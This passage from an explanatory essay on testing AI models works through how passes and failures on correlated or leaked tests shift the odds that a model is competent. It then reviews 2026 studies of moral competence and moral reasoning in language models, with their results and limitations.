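A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so even odds become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. A pass on a second test with the same figures makes the odds 9 to 1, or 90%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. Starting from even odds, one pass and one failure therefore leave odds of 3 to 7, or 30%.

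In this example, a failure moves the odds further than a pass does because competent systems rarely fail. An unfair test weakens the evidence from both passes and failures. If a confusing format makes 30% of competent systems fail, and 70% of incompetent systems still fail, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If leaked questions let 60% of incompetent systems pass, and 90% of competent systems still pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

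Multiplying by 3 each time is valid only if the tests fail independently. Among incompetent systems, those that pass the first test must be no likelier than the others to pass the second, and the same must hold among competent systems. Otherwise the tester has to use the probability of passing the second test given a pass on the first. The table shows how much this can matter if 90% of competent systems that pass the first test also pass the second:

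| Incompetent systems that pass the second test after passing the first | Effect of the second pass | Odds after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | × 3 | 9 to 1 |
| 60% | × 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 90% | × 1 | 3 to 1 |

The last row could describe two question sets from the same website. Any model that had stored one would probably have stored the other, so the second pass adds nothing. Ten independent passes would raise even odds to 59,049 to 1, but ten passes on leaked sets might leave them at little more than 3 to 1. Failures can share a cause too, since a model that can't produce the required format will fail every test that uses it, whether or not it is competent.

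The tests should therefore have different weaknesses. A leaked question set would not help a model with a fact that the tester invented and taught it last week. A lenient grader would not affect a program that searches the rota for a name. An intervention on the model's internal activity has its own problems, but a hint in the wording is unlikely to explain why it changes the April rota but not the February one. Passing one test of each kind is stronger evidence than passing four sets of similar questions.

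The tester needs to estimate how often competent and incompetent systems pass. For competent systems, she can start with the pass rate of people who plainly understand retirement. If only 60% of them pass, a pass by a model multiplies the odds that it is competent by 2 instead of 3. For incompetent systems, she could train small models on the answers to published questions, or program the shallow rule that drops anyone named near the word "retired", and count how often these pass. Neither group will match the models she cares about exactly, so she should try a range of pass rates and check whether her verdict changes. The verdict also depends on the starting odds, so someone who starts at 1 to 9 needs two independent passes, each multiplying the odds by 3, to reach even odds.

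### Moral competence as a test case

Researchers who study moral judgement in language models face all these problems, and they often lack an agreed right answer as well. In February 2026, *Nature* published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities. According to a university news article featuring co-author Joshua May (UAB Reporter, 2026), its central distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues call the risk of confusing the two the "facsimile problem". A model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable underlying commitments (*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, 2026).

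Haas and colleagues want to expose imitation with adversarial tests, which use questions that the models have not seen, written so that a model can't succeed by guessing what people would like to hear. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want testers to repeat each question in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg similarly found that biases in how researchers presented the options had confounded earlier results.

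Passing a test designed to expose imitation isn't enough to confirm that a model is competent. Its answers also have to depend on the right things. Haas and colleagues propose varying both the morally relevant and the irrelevant details of each case. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer for the party but not for the day, just as it should change the July rota when Marta comes back and ignore her new boat. May doesn't think that current systems have moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the question is partly one of definition, since a strong sense of the term also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A test of inferences could not establish that a model has these.

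Most earlier studies were narrower. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one scored models on their verdicts, and 52 compared these with a reference standard such as the majority view of paid volunteers. Snoswell and colleagues object that there is often no single verdict to match, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts are within reasonable bounds, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable ones. About half of the papers asked for justifications, but none addressed the problem seen with the cosine by investigating whether the justifications were the real basis of the verdicts.

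Kilov and colleagues broke moral reasoning into steps. Six models and some members of the public read short cases, identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 raters then compared pairs of responses without knowing who had written them. The first experiment used 12 published cases. The second used 12 new cases with irrelevant details and no morally loaded language, and it also included professional philosophers.

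The researchers converted the comparisons into a score β for each system, with the public at 0. A system's chance of beating the public's response is 1/(1 + e^−β), so a score of 0.33 means winning about 58% of the time. The table shows the chances for identifying relevant features, with β in brackets:

| | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% (0.33) | No significant difference |
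| o1 | 56% (0.24) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% (0.17) | 47% (−0.14) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% (0.14) | 41% (−0.35) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% (−0.21) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Philosophers | Not included | No significant difference |

Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may overestimate models by doing the hardest part of the task for them. The results suggest this, but the second experiment used new cases, wording with fewer hints, and human responses written by different people. The models' drop relative to humans could therefore reflect leaked cases in the first experiment, missing hints in the second, or a stronger human sample. Humans also had an advantage in both experiments, because the researchers chose the best of several human responses to each case but used each model's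 first response. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five questions, so either expertise doesn't help much with such cases or the raters could not recognise it.

A tester also cannot multiply the evidence from the five questions as if the questions were independent. The same response supplied the answers to all of them, a good list of features makes the later steps easier, and an attractive style could win every comparison. The researchers say their experiments were not designed to measure how the skills are correlated.

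Newer models seem to have overcome the weakness. Lazar reports a later study by his group with 1,000 generated cases, in which models picked out largely the same features whether or not the researchers added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat or other distractions. The distractions completely disrupted a very small model with 0.5 billion parameters. This is good evidence that they no longer disrupt capable models much, though a model could be consistently wrong about what matters. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

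Low scores in this field have turned out to be just as hard to interpret. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on ethics. Models had to supply the conclusion from the premises, or the premises from the conclusion. The score combined precision P, the share of a model's claims that were right, with recall R, which in this context means the share of the right claims that it found:

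F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that lists four conclusions, including the single right one, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4. Twelve models averaged between 0.39 and 0.51.

The researchers read Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning and found that it was losing points by listing too many claims, stating conclusions too generally, and splitting a conclusion such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two halves, neither of which the grader accepted. They had suspected that it might be refusing to discuss controversial arguments, but it was not. They then tested the effects of format and framing on five models. Telling Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its F1 on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66, and three other models gained similarly. Explaining what counts as an argument also helped most models. Giving every model the same improved instructions raised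 the average from 0.51 to 0.58.

Kierans and colleagues attribute much of the original shortfall to format and framing. But working out how many premises an argument needs is arguably part of reconstructing it, so some of the gain may have another source. Removing the encyclopedia passage often raised scores and otherwise barely lowered them, and they infer that the models already knew these well-known arguments. But the premises were still in the prompt, so a model could have derived the conclusion from them. Testing models on new arguments would help separate the two explanations.

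Their grader was a language model that agreed only moderately with a person. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was about 0.52. If right and wrong matches were equally common, the two would agree 76% of the time. People also haven't been scored on the benchmark, so nobody knows whether 0.58 is poor. Lazar makes the same complaint about MoReBench, in which the best models met 60% to 70% of the criteria that philosophers had written for judging moral analyses. When his group asked models to write such criteria themselves, the models scored up to 89%. He concludes that models have solved, or soon could solve, reasoning well about a single case in text.

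He is less confident that their judgements fit together across cases. With Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, he wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each statement describing a better option than the last. In an invented example, a set might describe curing 10 patients, then 20, then 50. Models put the statements in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then asked them to choose between each statement and an unrelated one, such as opening a library. A model that prefers curing 50 patients to curing 20 should choose curing 50 over the library at least as often as it chooses curing 20 over the library. The best models followed this pattern in 70% to 80% of cases, and a base model in 10%. But the rate for each statement came from only 20 choices. If a model's true rates for two neighbouring statements were 50% and 55%, chance would put them in the wrong order about a third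 of the time. Unless the scoring allowed for this, some of the apparent incoherence is noise.
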